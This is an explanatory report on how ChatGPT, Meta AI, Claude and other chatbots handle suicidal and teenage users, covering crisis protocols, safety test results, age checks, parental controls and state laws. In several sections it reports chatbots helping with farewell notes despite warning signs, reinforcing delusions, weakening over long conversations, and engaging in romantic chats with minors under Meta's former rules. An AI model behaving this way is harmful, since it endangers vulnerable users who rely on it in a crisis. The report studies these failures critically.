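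A direct call to emergency services could save a teenager whose parents are asleep or abroad. But OpenAI may not know where the user is, and a police officer at the door can frighten someone already in distress. If users expected such visits, some would probably stop telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, and then neither the model nor a reviewer could respond.

### How many users are at risk

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and some users were in both groups.

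These small percentages represent many people. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that more than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the percentages had not changed, about 1.35 million of those users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 630,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania.

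OpenAI's October 2025 estimates are the best available guide to how many people the crisis protocol has to serve, and NPR was still relying on them in September 2026. The 0.15% figure leaves out users who only hinted at suicide, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

### How often replies met OpenAI's standard

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and tested it on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new model's replies met the company's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model.

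OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model avoided prohibited content more often in two narrower tests. The rate rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for self-harm intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for self-harm instructions.

OpenAI chose these cases because its models handled them badly, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. For real conversations, it reported only that replies falling short of its standard had become 65% less common. It did not say how common they had been, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people in crisis still got a poor reply.

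OpenAI also set the standard itself, and software graded the large tests. Human experts would not have settled every case either, since clinicians who judged the same replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Why protection can weaken in long conversations

In August 2025, the month the Raines sued over their son's death, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training could degrade. ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many more messages it might give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules.

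This probably happens because a language model generates each reply from the conversation so far. A statement about suicide makes up much of a short exchange but little of one with hundreds of messages, where the model tends to continue the tone and assumptions that have built up. For example, if a user and the model have spent weeks writing a dark story, the model may respond to another dark request as if it were part of the story.

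When a user starts a new conversation, ChatGPT may have no record of what they said the day before. Without that record, it has no reason to be careful with an ordinary request for help with a letter.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on tests it had built from long conversations in which its models were likely to fail. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further training to help ChatGPT connect a request with earlier warning signs. It also introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a specialised model writes about earlier conversations. ChatGPT uses these summaries only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited but unspecified time.

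OpenAI reported that safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. A model that was already 95% reliable could not improve by half, so the May tests must have been harder than the October tests or scored differently. The two sets of results therefore don't show a trend.

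OpenAI also checked the summaries, which scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat a healthy user as suicidal in a later conversation, and the user might not know why.

### What independent tests found

Outside researchers have found that chatbots now rarely give dangerous answers to the most alarming questions. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama with 30 questions that clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. The researchers asked every question 100 times in each chatbot's consumer version and 100 times through its API, which developers use to build their own products. They counted how often each chatbot answered directly, with specific information or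 guidance.

For very-high-risk questions, the consumer versions gave direct answers 4.6% of the time and the APIs 24.8%. For high-risk questions, the rates were 48.4% and 80.1%. A small company's app built on a well-known model's API may therefore protect users less than the model maker's own app.

In the study, ChatGPT answered directly 64.6% of the time and Claude 78.1%. These rates don't show which chatbot is safest, because a direct answer to a low-risk question can be what a worried parent or a student needs. The study scored each answer in isolation, so its results reveal little about conversations that become dangerous gradually.

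Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger test of long conversations in August 2026. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and had them talk to 77 versions of models from eight developers. Automated judges scored more than 50,000 conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they did more than older ones to connect users with other people.

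Transluce also found that the companies' own apps were not generally safer than the APIs, except that the apps showed banners with crisis resources. This seems to conflict with the five-chatbot study, but the two studies measured different things, and Transluce included models released as late as July 2026. Newer models may have some built-in protections that once existed only in the apps.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how real people discuss mental health with their chatbots, which made the simulated users more realistic. Transluce also depended on the companies for special access to their systems, so readers may reasonably question its independence. It published the transcripts, the scoring rules and a template of its legal agreements so others can check the results.

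Chatbots do worse at referring people to help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research by Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. According to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, 19 clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 realistic dialogues, which Scale AI used to test 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. In about 35% of the dialogues, the model recognised the user's distress but offered no useful resources. The models did worse in longer conversations.

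A missing referral is a serious failure because California and New York require at least a referral. The 35% is an average across all the models, though, and a banner in the ChatGPT app could supply a hotline number that the model left out. Banners can also fail to appear. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), which reviews published tests and appears on an app maker's website, cites one test in which a consumer health chatbot displayed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases of suicidal thoughts.

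Four licensed clinicians defined a minimally adequate reply for Sentio's *Original Research*, which tested six chatbots with 180 high-risk messages. They said the reply should acknowledge the risk, express concern, encourage the user to seek help, name a specific resource and invite the user to keep talking. A reply that contained only a hotline number could satisfy the referral duty in SB 243 but lack most of these elements.

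Mpathic, which tests models for AI developers, studied how models respond to warning signs that users do not state outright. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each for six major models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble when risk appeared subtly or developed over a long conversation. GeekWire added that even when the models recognised distress, their replies consistently fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate. Mpathic has a commercial interest in finding problems it can help fix, but Transluce and Scale AI found similar weaknesses with different methods.

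### When a user only hints at suicide

ChatGPT is designed to respond to a plain statement such as "I want to kill myself" with a referral, which matches the legal trigger well. OpenAI reserves alerts for more serious cases, so someone who has suicidal thoughts but no plan may get the hotline number without human review, which both state laws allow.

Suicidal ideation is harder to recognize when a user only hints at it. For example, a woman might tell ChatGPT on Monday that her family would manage better without her, and on Tuesday ask it to help write a loving letter to each of her children. She has not mentioned suicide, but a court might decide that the two messages together express suicidal ideation. OpenAI's safety summaries could help the model connect the messages, which a system that looked at each message alone could not do.

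Transluce found that recent models still miss some of these connections. They sometimes helped with farewell notes, or with creative writing whose details suggested that the user was describing their own suicide. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios (*Study*, 2026) that models are poor at detecting the danger behind such requests and carry out the task anyway.

In September 2025, OpenAI said it would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even in creative writing. The chatbot may therefore refuse to help a 16-year-old write about a friend's suicide. Adults have more freedom to write about the subject, which helps novelists and bereaved people but requires ChatGPT to distinguish fiction from stories that are really about the user.

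A model that gave a hotline number after every sad scene would reach more people in danger. It would also interrupt many writers who were safe, and they might learn to ignore the message even if they later needed it.

### Psychosis and mania

The crisis duties in California and New York do not cover psychosis or mania. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes he can drive around the clock. He is in danger and may endanger others, but he has not expressed suicidal ideation. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest before he did anything.

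The October 2025 update raised the share of acceptable replies from 27% to 93% in OpenAI's own test of replies to people with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Transluce also found progress. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of its simulated conversations, while GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%.

OpenAI did more than the crisis laws require when it trained the model for these cases. But Trusted Contact covers only suicide, so the sleepless driver's wife would get no alert even if he had named her as his contact. She could learn of the danger only if ChatGPT persuaded him to tell someone, which is hard when a person feels wonderful and sees no problem.

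### Adults without a contact

An adult who has not set up Trusted Contact gets a reply and a hotline number, but OpenAI has nobody to alert. The company told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it during registration. When she asked the chatbot about the feature, it at first suggested she was thinking of another app.

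Trusted Contact was also unavailable in ChatGPT's voice mode in September 2026. OpenAI said it was working on this, and that ChatGPT might suggest the feature to someone who was typing about suicidal thoughts. Someone who sets it up at that point has to choose a contact, send an invitation and wait for an answer during a crisis. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency.

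People with experience of suicidal thoughts have asked for something similar. In focus groups held by Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, members of the nonprofit's peer support programmes said they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, was less sure that this would reach people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. She explained that many seriously suicidal people believe they are a burden on others, and that a prompt from a chatbot may not overcome that belief.

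An isolated adult may have nobody to nominate as a contact, so the people most likely to set one up are those who already have someone to confide in. The California and New York laws do not address this gap.

### False alarms and privacy

OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes alert a parent when there is no real danger, and argues that this is better than staying silent. False alarms are hard to avoid because suicidal conversations are rare. By OpenAI's estimate, about 150 of every 100,000 users show signs of suicidal planning. A monitoring system that detected 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people at risk and nearly 1,000 who are not, so about 88% of its flags would be wrong.

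Human reviewers can remove many of these errors before anyone gets a message, but only by reading private conversations. In this example, most of those conversations come from people who were never in danger. OpenAI limits the reviewers' access, but a user who discusses a divorce or an assault may not want a stranger at the company to read about it.

A brief alert protects the user's privacy but gives the recipient little information. A father who learns only that his son may be at risk of self-harm doesn't know whether the boy described a plan or a passing thought, so he may overreact or accept the first reassurance he gets. More detail would help him judge the risk, but it could also expose a secret unrelated to the boy's immediate safety.

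The case for accepting false alarms is stronger for minors, since a parent is usually responsible for the child and able to help, but it weakens if the parent is causing the distress. Alerting a parent could make a teenager less safe if the teenager has written about abuse at home as well as self-harm, so a reviewer needs to notice the mention of abuse before sending an alert. Adults avoid most of this problem because they choose their own contact.

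### Does a hotline message help?

A hotline referral is quick, costs almost nothing, and can reach someone who has told no one else. Some evidence suggests that people act on these referrals. Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit that offers support by text message, said that people who learned of the service from chatbots had already contacted it. She also said it was still unclear how a chatbot should hand a person over to a human and how effective its recommendations are.

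A stock reply with a phone number can do harm if it replaces a conversation, because a user who has just disclosed something painful may feel dismissed. For this reason, the clinicians in Sentio's test wanted replies to give a resource and also invite the user to keep talking. But if the chatbot is too good at listening, the user may feel less need to call anyone, even though the chatbot cannot help in person.

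OpenAI's published results measure the quality of ChatGPT's replies, not whether users then contacted a hotline or got better. The annual reports California requires will not show this either, because a company could report how many referrals it made without knowing whether anyone used them.

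## Meta restricts teenagers' access to AI characters

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, offers two kinds of chatbot in its apps. Meta AI is a general assistant similar to ChatGPT, while AI characters are chatbots with their own personalities, similar to those on Character.AI. In January 2026, Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to AI characters but could still use Meta AI. Five months earlier, Reuters had revealed internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children.

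### The rules that Reuters revealed

The Reuters report, published in Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), described an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, the 200-page document defined which replies were acceptable, though not necessarily desirable. One section covered users who describe themselves as children. It allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with them and to call a child's body "a work of art".

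That section would have made it hard for Meta to argue that when a user gave her age, only its software received it and nobody at the company knew. Meta's staff had planned for such users and decided how the chatbot could treat them.

Computing's *Meta's AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reported that the rules covered Meta's assistant and the other chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. It called their inclusion an error. In a letter to the company, Senator Ed Markey found this inexplicable because Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had reportedly approved the document. Markey again urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether.

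Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the day after the report. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he demanded that the company preserve its records and hand over documents so that Congress could investigate. By then, Meta had already removed the passages in response to Reuters.

Meta responded to the criticism within weeks with new rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. By October, teenagers could talk only to a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. Meta had also designed the characters to avoid age-inappropriate discussions of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers, and to direct teenagers to expert help when appropriate.

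### The parental controls planned in October 2025

On 17 October 2025, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that Meta planned to launch new parental controls early the next year. Parents would be able to turn off their teenager's one-on-one chats with all AI characters or block particular characters, but they would not be able to turn off Meta's AI assistant. They would also see which topics their teenager discussed with the characters and the assistant.

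Parents could already limit a teenager's total time in an app to as little as 15 minutes a day, including time spent talking to chatbots. Meta had also announced that week that its chatbots should avoid replies to teenagers that would seem out of place in a film for ages 13 and over. It later added a note that the Motion Picture Association, which oversees US film ratings, had not worked on or endorsed the settings. Nobody rates the chatbots' conversations, so the comparison with films gives parents only a rough idea of what Meta intends.

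The Federal Trade Commission had ordered Meta and other companies to answer questions about their chatbots the month before. ETCentric's *Meta Bolsters Parental Controls for AI in Wake of FTC Inquiry* noted that the plan followed the inquiry, but Mosseri and Wang attributed it to parents' concerns and did not mention the agency. The inquiry may have led Meta to act sooner, but the FTC had not ordered any change to the product.

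### Why Meta withdrew the characters

On 23 January 2026, before it had launched the controls for characters, Meta announced that it would temporarily pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide, starting "in the coming weeks". The pause covered users who had given a teenager's birth date and those who claimed to be adults but whom Meta suspected of being teenagers based on its age-prediction technology.

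Meta said it was building a new version of the characters and wanted the parental controls to work with that version. It said parents had asked for more insight and control, according to The Hans India's *Meta Pauses AI Character Access for Teens Ahead of New Safety Update*. Diallo (2026) reported in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* that the new characters would keep to education, sport and hobbies.

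The AI characters available to teenagers were already supposed to keep to those subjects. Meta's explanation therefore gives a better reason for delaying the controls than for removing the characters. Meta could have left the characters in place until the new version was ready, unless it doubted that the restrictions worked.

Meta also faced two trials. One, in Los Angeles, concerned harm to children from social media and was due to begin the week after the announcement, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). In the other, due in early February, New Mexico accused Meta of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) reported that Meta's lawyers had tried to exclude testimony about its chatbots from the New Mexico case, and that the Texas attorney general was also investigating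 the company.

The timing of the pause suggests that Meta may have wanted to avoid embarrassment in front of a jury, and its attempt to exclude the testimony shows that it saw chatbots as a risk in court. But the trials were mainly about social media, and Meta never cited them as a reason for the pause. California's SB 243, which had taken effect three weeks earlier, did not require companies to block minors' access to AI characters.

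The pause lasted well beyond the spring. Meta's announcements about teenagers and AI in April and July 2026 dealt only with the assistant and gave no date for the characters' return. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids* that in October the company launched Waddle World, an AI app in which children raise a virtual pet. The app is a separate product for a younger audience and did not restore teenagers' access to AI characters.

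| | AI characters | Meta AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' access in October 2025 | A limited group, on approved subjects | Available |
| Teenagers' access under the 2026 pause | None | Available |
| Parents' power to turn it off | Planned, then overtaken by the pause | Not part of the October 2025 plan |
| What supervising parents see | No new chats to report | Broad topics from the past seven days |
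| Alerts to parents about self-harm | None needed while access is paused | Since July 2026, in four countries at first |

### What parents can see of the assistant

The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Meta launched the topic reports on 23 April 2026. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) described a new Insights tab for parents who had set up supervision on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram. The tab was initially available in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil. It showed parents topics such as School or Entertainment, even for questions the assistant had declined to answer.

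Meta's help page, *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, says the tab shows at most ten topics from the past seven days, which the teenager can also see. Parents cannot read the messages or the replies. For example, a question about helping a friend whose brothers ignore him would appear as "Relationships". Very short messages may not produce a topic.

The tab can also mislead parents. When a teenager asks about one subject, Meta shows the broader topic with every subject it might include. If a girl asks about a sore knee, her father could see an entry for health and wellbeing that also lists emotional health and substance use. He cannot tell from the tab which subject she asked about. Meta offers parents open-ended conversation starters, written with the Cyberbullying Research Center, and advises them to look at the topics with their teenager.

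Until October 2026, a teenager could avoid the reports by using Meta's separate app for the assistant. According to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026), Meta extended supervision to that app on 5 October. Parents can also choose a stricter setting there, Limited Content, which makes the assistant decline a broader range of requests. Meta had introduced this setting for the assistant on Instagram in July.

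These tools work only if a parent supervises the account. Meta reported in April that the number of supervised US teenagers had more than doubled in a year, but did not give the number. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, objected in Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking* that the tools make parents, rather than the platform, responsible for safety. The criticism applies less to the content rules, which cover every teen account, supervised or not.

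### What happens when a teenager mentions self-harm

Meta's help page states that the assistant will not discuss suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic or sexual conversations with them, and will point them to help when appropriate. If a teenager suggests they may be thinking about suicide or self-harm, the assistant directs them to a helpline and encourages them to talk to a parent or another trusted adult.

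Meta asked more than 75 clinicians who specialise in teenagers' mental health to review the assistant's replies to hundreds of prompts. The company said in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (16 July 2026) that it was using their comments to make the assistant acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly.

Meta also began alerting parents that day, through Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. It planned to extend the alerts worldwide by the end of the year. They work as follows:

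1. A dedicated AI system looks for conversations in which a teenager refers to hurting themselves, including subtle references.
2. A person reviews every conversation the system flags.
3. If the reviewer finds signs of risk, or if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the supervising parent and provides advice from experts.

Before July, a supervising parent might have learned only that a child had asked about health and wellbeing, a topic that also covers exercise. Meta now alerts parents even in ambiguous cases, whereas OpenAI requires a serious concern. Meta's rule should therefore reach more teenagers in danger, but it will also frighten more parents without cause, which Meta accepts. Meta did not say how quickly its reviewers would act.

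Meta's main new measure for adults, still in development, was a way to contact emergency services if anyone's conversation with the assistant suggested an imminent risk of suicide. Meta already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. OpenAI had decided against such reports on privacy grounds. Meta's experience with posts may not carry over easily to chatbot conversations, since people usually expect someone to read what they post on a social network.

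Little outside evidence shows how well the assistant follows these rules. Meta did not publish how many replies its clinicians found inappropriate. The study of five chatbots' answers to questions about suicide included Llama, Meta's family of models, but did not test the protections on teen accounts. Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul* cites a September 2025 report that found several Instagram safety features ineffective. The article also says the report found "romantic or sensual" chatbot conversations, but that phrase comes from the internal rules that Reuters had revealed a month earlier. Those rules permitted such conversations, but only testing could show how often they happened.

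### How Meta identifies teenagers

Meta starts with the birth date a user gives, then looks for evidence that it is false. *Meta's AI Will Now Guess Your Age On Instagram* (Athrappully, 2026) describes the evidence, citing Larry Magid, who runs the nonprofit ConnectSafely. The software examines profiles, posts, captions and comments for clues such as a school grade or a birthday. It can also analyse photos and videos for general visual signs of age. Magid said this was not facial recognition, because the software estimates an age range without identifying the person.

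A social network has some advantages over a chatbot company in identifying minors. If a user who claims to be 22 posts a photo of a cake with 15 candles, that is better evidence of age than a question about algebra. But a teenager who only watches videos and talks to the assistant may leave few such clues, and the signals Magid listed did not include conversations with Meta AI.

When Meta suspects that a user is a teenager, it applies Teen Account settings. Users aged 13 to 15 need a parent's permission to loosen some protections, while those aged 16 and 17 can change more of them without permission. If Meta suspects that a user is under 13, it deactivates the account and deletes it unless the user provides proof of age. In Australia, Meta also uses the age range that Apple shares with apps when a parent has set up a teenager's phone.

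On 9 November 2026 Meta announced a worldwide expansion of its age-prediction technology on Instagram, which it expected to bring millions more teenagers under the protections. Part of the pressure to expand came from Meta's promise to US states in August that it would get better at finding 13- to 17-year-olds who give an adult's birth date. That promise does not explain the expansion outside the United States, and Meta was already using age prediction before the states' case went to trial.

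### A settlement about social media

Meta made the promise in a settlement with 52 attorneys general of US states and territories. Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* reports that the settlement ended a trial in Oakland, California, over claims that Meta had deliberately addicted children to its platforms and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Florida did not join the settlement, nor did New Mexico, which had already won its own case against Meta.

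Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the terms, which needed a court's approval. Teenagers on Facebook and Instagram would get a default limit of two hours a day, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. The list does not mention AI characters or the Meta AI assistant. It exempts direct messages from the time limit and the night block but does not specify whether a chat with Meta AI counts as one. If it does, teenagers could still talk to the assistant during the night block.

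An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years, but the audits may reveal little about the company's assistant because the settlement has no chatbot terms. On the day of the settlement, Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser said that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). Eight states sued OpenAI seven weeks later.

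### Whether the assistant is a companion chatbot

Meta's AI characters are easier to classify as companion chatbots than its assistant is, because legislators had in mind chatbots with a personality and an open-ended relationship with the user. Removing teenagers' access to the characters reduced Meta's exposure to companion-chatbot laws. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, but Meta still offers it through the assistant. A lonely 15-year-old can still talk to Meta AI about her life every day. The assistant should refuse to act as her romantic partner, but friendship is not on Meta's list of subjects it refuses.

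California's SB 243 probably covers the assistant, because the law applies to chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs. Meta's advice to parents would help a plaintiff, since it suggests asking teenagers whether they have ever asked AI something because that felt easier than asking a person. The prompts in the settlement would not satisfy the law's requirement to give known minors reminders every three hours. They apply to Facebook and Instagram but not to the separate Meta AI app, and Meta does not describe them as a reminder that the chatbot isn't human.

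Meta has a better argument under New York's narrower definition, because an assistant that avoids sensitive subjects with teenagers may rarely ask unprompted about their feelings. If a court agreed, New York's law would not require the assistant to detect suicidal thoughts or refer anyone to a hotline. Teenagers and adults would then depend on protections that Meta adopted voluntarily and could change. For adults, Meta had not announced any alerts to a friend or relative.

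## Claude, Gemini and Grok choose different minimum ages

OpenAI and Meta admit teenagers and restrict what their chatbots may discuss with them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, admits only adults to its consumer app. Google admits teenagers to Gemini, along with younger children whose parents manage their accounts. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a minimum age of 13 for Grok but gave it animated companions that flirt with users.

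The minimum age a company sets affects its legal duties because California's SB 243 requires extra protections only for users the operator knows are minors. A company that allows teenagers learns which users are minors when they give their real ages, and must then provide those protections. If a company bans teenagers, it can close any teenager's account it finds, but the minors it misses get the adult service.

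| | Claude | Gemini | Grok in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 18 | Usually 13, or younger through a parent | 13, with a parent's permission until 18 |
| A 15-year-old who gives her true age | Gets no account | Gets protections for teenagers | Gets an account, on which a parent can turn on Kids Mode |
| A 15-year-old who claims to be an adult | Gets the adult service until Anthropic notices | Gets the adult service unless Google estimates that she is a minor | Gets the adult service |

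### How Anthropic looks for minors

Anthropic said in December 2025 that it requires Claude users to be 18 or over because younger users face a higher risk of harm from conversations with chatbots. Anyone who opens an account must confirm that they meet this age requirement. Teenagers can easily do this too, so enforcing the rule depends on Anthropic identifying underage users later.

If a user tells Claude they are under 18, a classifier flags the statement for review, and Anthropic disables the account once it confirms that the user is a minor. ChatGPT, by contrast, left testers who said they were 13 in its adult version. Anthropic was also developing a second classifier for subtler signs of age. By June 2026, *Age assurance on Claude* said that Anthropic disabled accounts based on "indicators of minor activity", so the company had probably begun to act on more than direct statements. The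 document did not list the indicators or give an error rate.

Anthropic also gets age information from app stores. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that new laws in certain US states require the stores to verify users' ages and share the results with developers. If a store identifies someone as under 18, the Claude mobile app blocks them from creating an account or signing in. Anthropic is introducing the block in stages as the state laws take effect.

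The app store's information can expose a false answer about age given to Claude, but only if the store has the user's correct age. The block applies to the mobile app, so a teenager turned away on her phone could presumably try again in a browser, where Anthropic would have to identify her as underage from her conversations.

### How an adult gets an account back

An adult whom Anthropic mistakes for a minor loses access to Claude altogether, whereas ChatGPT would move the same person to a teen mode. Anthropic emails the user a link to Yoti, an age-verification company. Anthropic lets the user choose among three methods:

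- taking a selfie, from which Yoti estimates an age;
- photographing a passport, driving licence or national ID card;
- sharing proof of being over 18 from Yoti's own app, if the user already has it.

Yoti deletes the images and personal data as soon as it has checked the user's age. Anthropic learns only whether the user passed, and reinstates the account if they did. OpenAI receives more detail from its vendor, Persona.

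Anthropic has a separate identity check that uses government documents. It lists being under 18 as one of the reasons it may ban someone after that check. People who believe they were wrongly suspended can submit an appeal form.

The checks were unpopular with some adults. In June 2026, Anthropic added a clause to its privacy policy under which users might have to verify their age or identity with a government ID "in certain circumstances". Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reported an immediate outcry, and some people predicted a dark new era for the internet. Yoti's selfie option partly addresses the objection because it lets adults prove their age without a document. But adults who refuse to provide a selfie or an ID, and don't have the Yoti app, stay locked out of their accounts.

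### Claude's crisis banner

State crisis laws cover people of every age, so the adults-only rule does not change Anthropic's duties to a user who expresses suicidal thoughts. Anthropic has published a protocol for these conversations, as SB 243 requires of companies whose chatbots it covers. The protocol's notice that Claude "may not be suitable for some individuals, including minors" closely resembles the disclosure in the law. Anthropic does not mention SB 243 in the protocol, but the wording suggests that the company prepared in case the law covers Claude.

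Anthropic trains Claude to respond to users in crisis with empathy and direct them to human support. A separate classifier scans active conversations in the consumer app and can display a banner with links to crisis services. ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the details of local services.

The classifier flags more than the laws require, including fiction centred on suicide or self-harm and requests for advice about helping someone else. This can help a person who presents their own distress as a story, but a novelist writing a suicide scene may see the banner too. Anthropic defends such mistakes in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, arguing that an unnecessary offer of support is better than a missed opportunity. Users can dismiss the banner, and Anthropic promises that using or ignoring the resources will not affect their account.

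By November 2026, the banner could also offer a safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental health tools. In about five minutes, a user writes down their warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. Neither Koko nor the helplines receive the user's conversations with Claude.

Once the banner has appeared, it does not return for about two hours, which spares users from repeated interruptions. But if someone dismisses it while writing a sad story and tells Claude an hour later that she wants to die, only Claude's own reply could refer her to a helpline.

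ChatGPT can alert a parent or chosen contact for some users, but Anthropic's protocol includes no such feature. The protocol describes internal procedures for assessing a risk that someone else reports, but a user who is alone with Claude has to contact the helpline themselves.

Age enforcement may also interfere with crisis support. If a 15-year-old mentions her age while discussing suicidal thoughts, the conversation could trigger both the banner and the review that closes her account. The protocol has no instructions for reviewers in that case. Closing the account immediately would enforce the minimum age, but she might take it as punishment for asking for help.

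### How Claude's replies scored

Anthropic publishes test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic reported two kinds of test on suicide and self-harm. A single-turn test checks the reply to one message. In a multi-turn test, Anthropic's experts specify a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The tested model passes only if it responds appropriately throughout the conversation.

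Anthropic ran both tests with and without the consumer app's system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before a conversation starts. The table shows the share of safe replies to risky single messages and the share of long conversations that passed. Margins of error (±) are in percentage points.

| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Single messages, consumer app | Long conversations, no system prompt | Long conversations, consumer app |
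|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 100% | 60% ± 14 | 94% ± 7 |
| Opus 5 | 99.3% | 100% | 69% ± 9 | 90% ± 9 |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 63% ± 10 | 90% ± 6 |
| Fable 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 58% ± 14 | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.7% | Not available in the app | 54% ± 14 | Not available in the app |

The models rarely refused harmless questions about the same subjects. In the consumer app, each model refused less than half a percent of them, so Anthropic did not achieve the high scores by making Claude avoid those subjects.

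Long conversations are much harder for the models, and the system prompt made a large difference in them. Fable 5.1 handled about six in ten appropriately without the prompt, compared with more than nine in ten in the app, which includes it. The margins of error are too wide to show that one model is better than another, but the prompt's effect is clear despite them. Much of the protection in long conversations therefore comes from instructions that Anthropic can strengthen or weaken in a day.

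Anthropic's experts also read the conversations. Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, was more direct than its predecessor in asking users whether they were having suicidal thoughts. It also avoided promising that calling a crisis line would never lead to contact with the emergency services. However, it sometimes implied that self-harm was a useful way of coping, and it could reinforce a user's fears about seeking help. Anthropic considered these remarks undesirable even though they came in replies that discouraged self-harm. It changed the app's system prompt before launch, but this only partly corrected the problem.

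The newer models scored lower in long conversations than some older ones had. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that, also without the system prompt, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and Opus 4.1 in 56%. Anthropic revises its tests between releases, so harder tests may explain some of the difference. But in June 2026 it also admitted that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had regressed in some replies about suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the system prompt had largely dealt with the problem in the consumer app.

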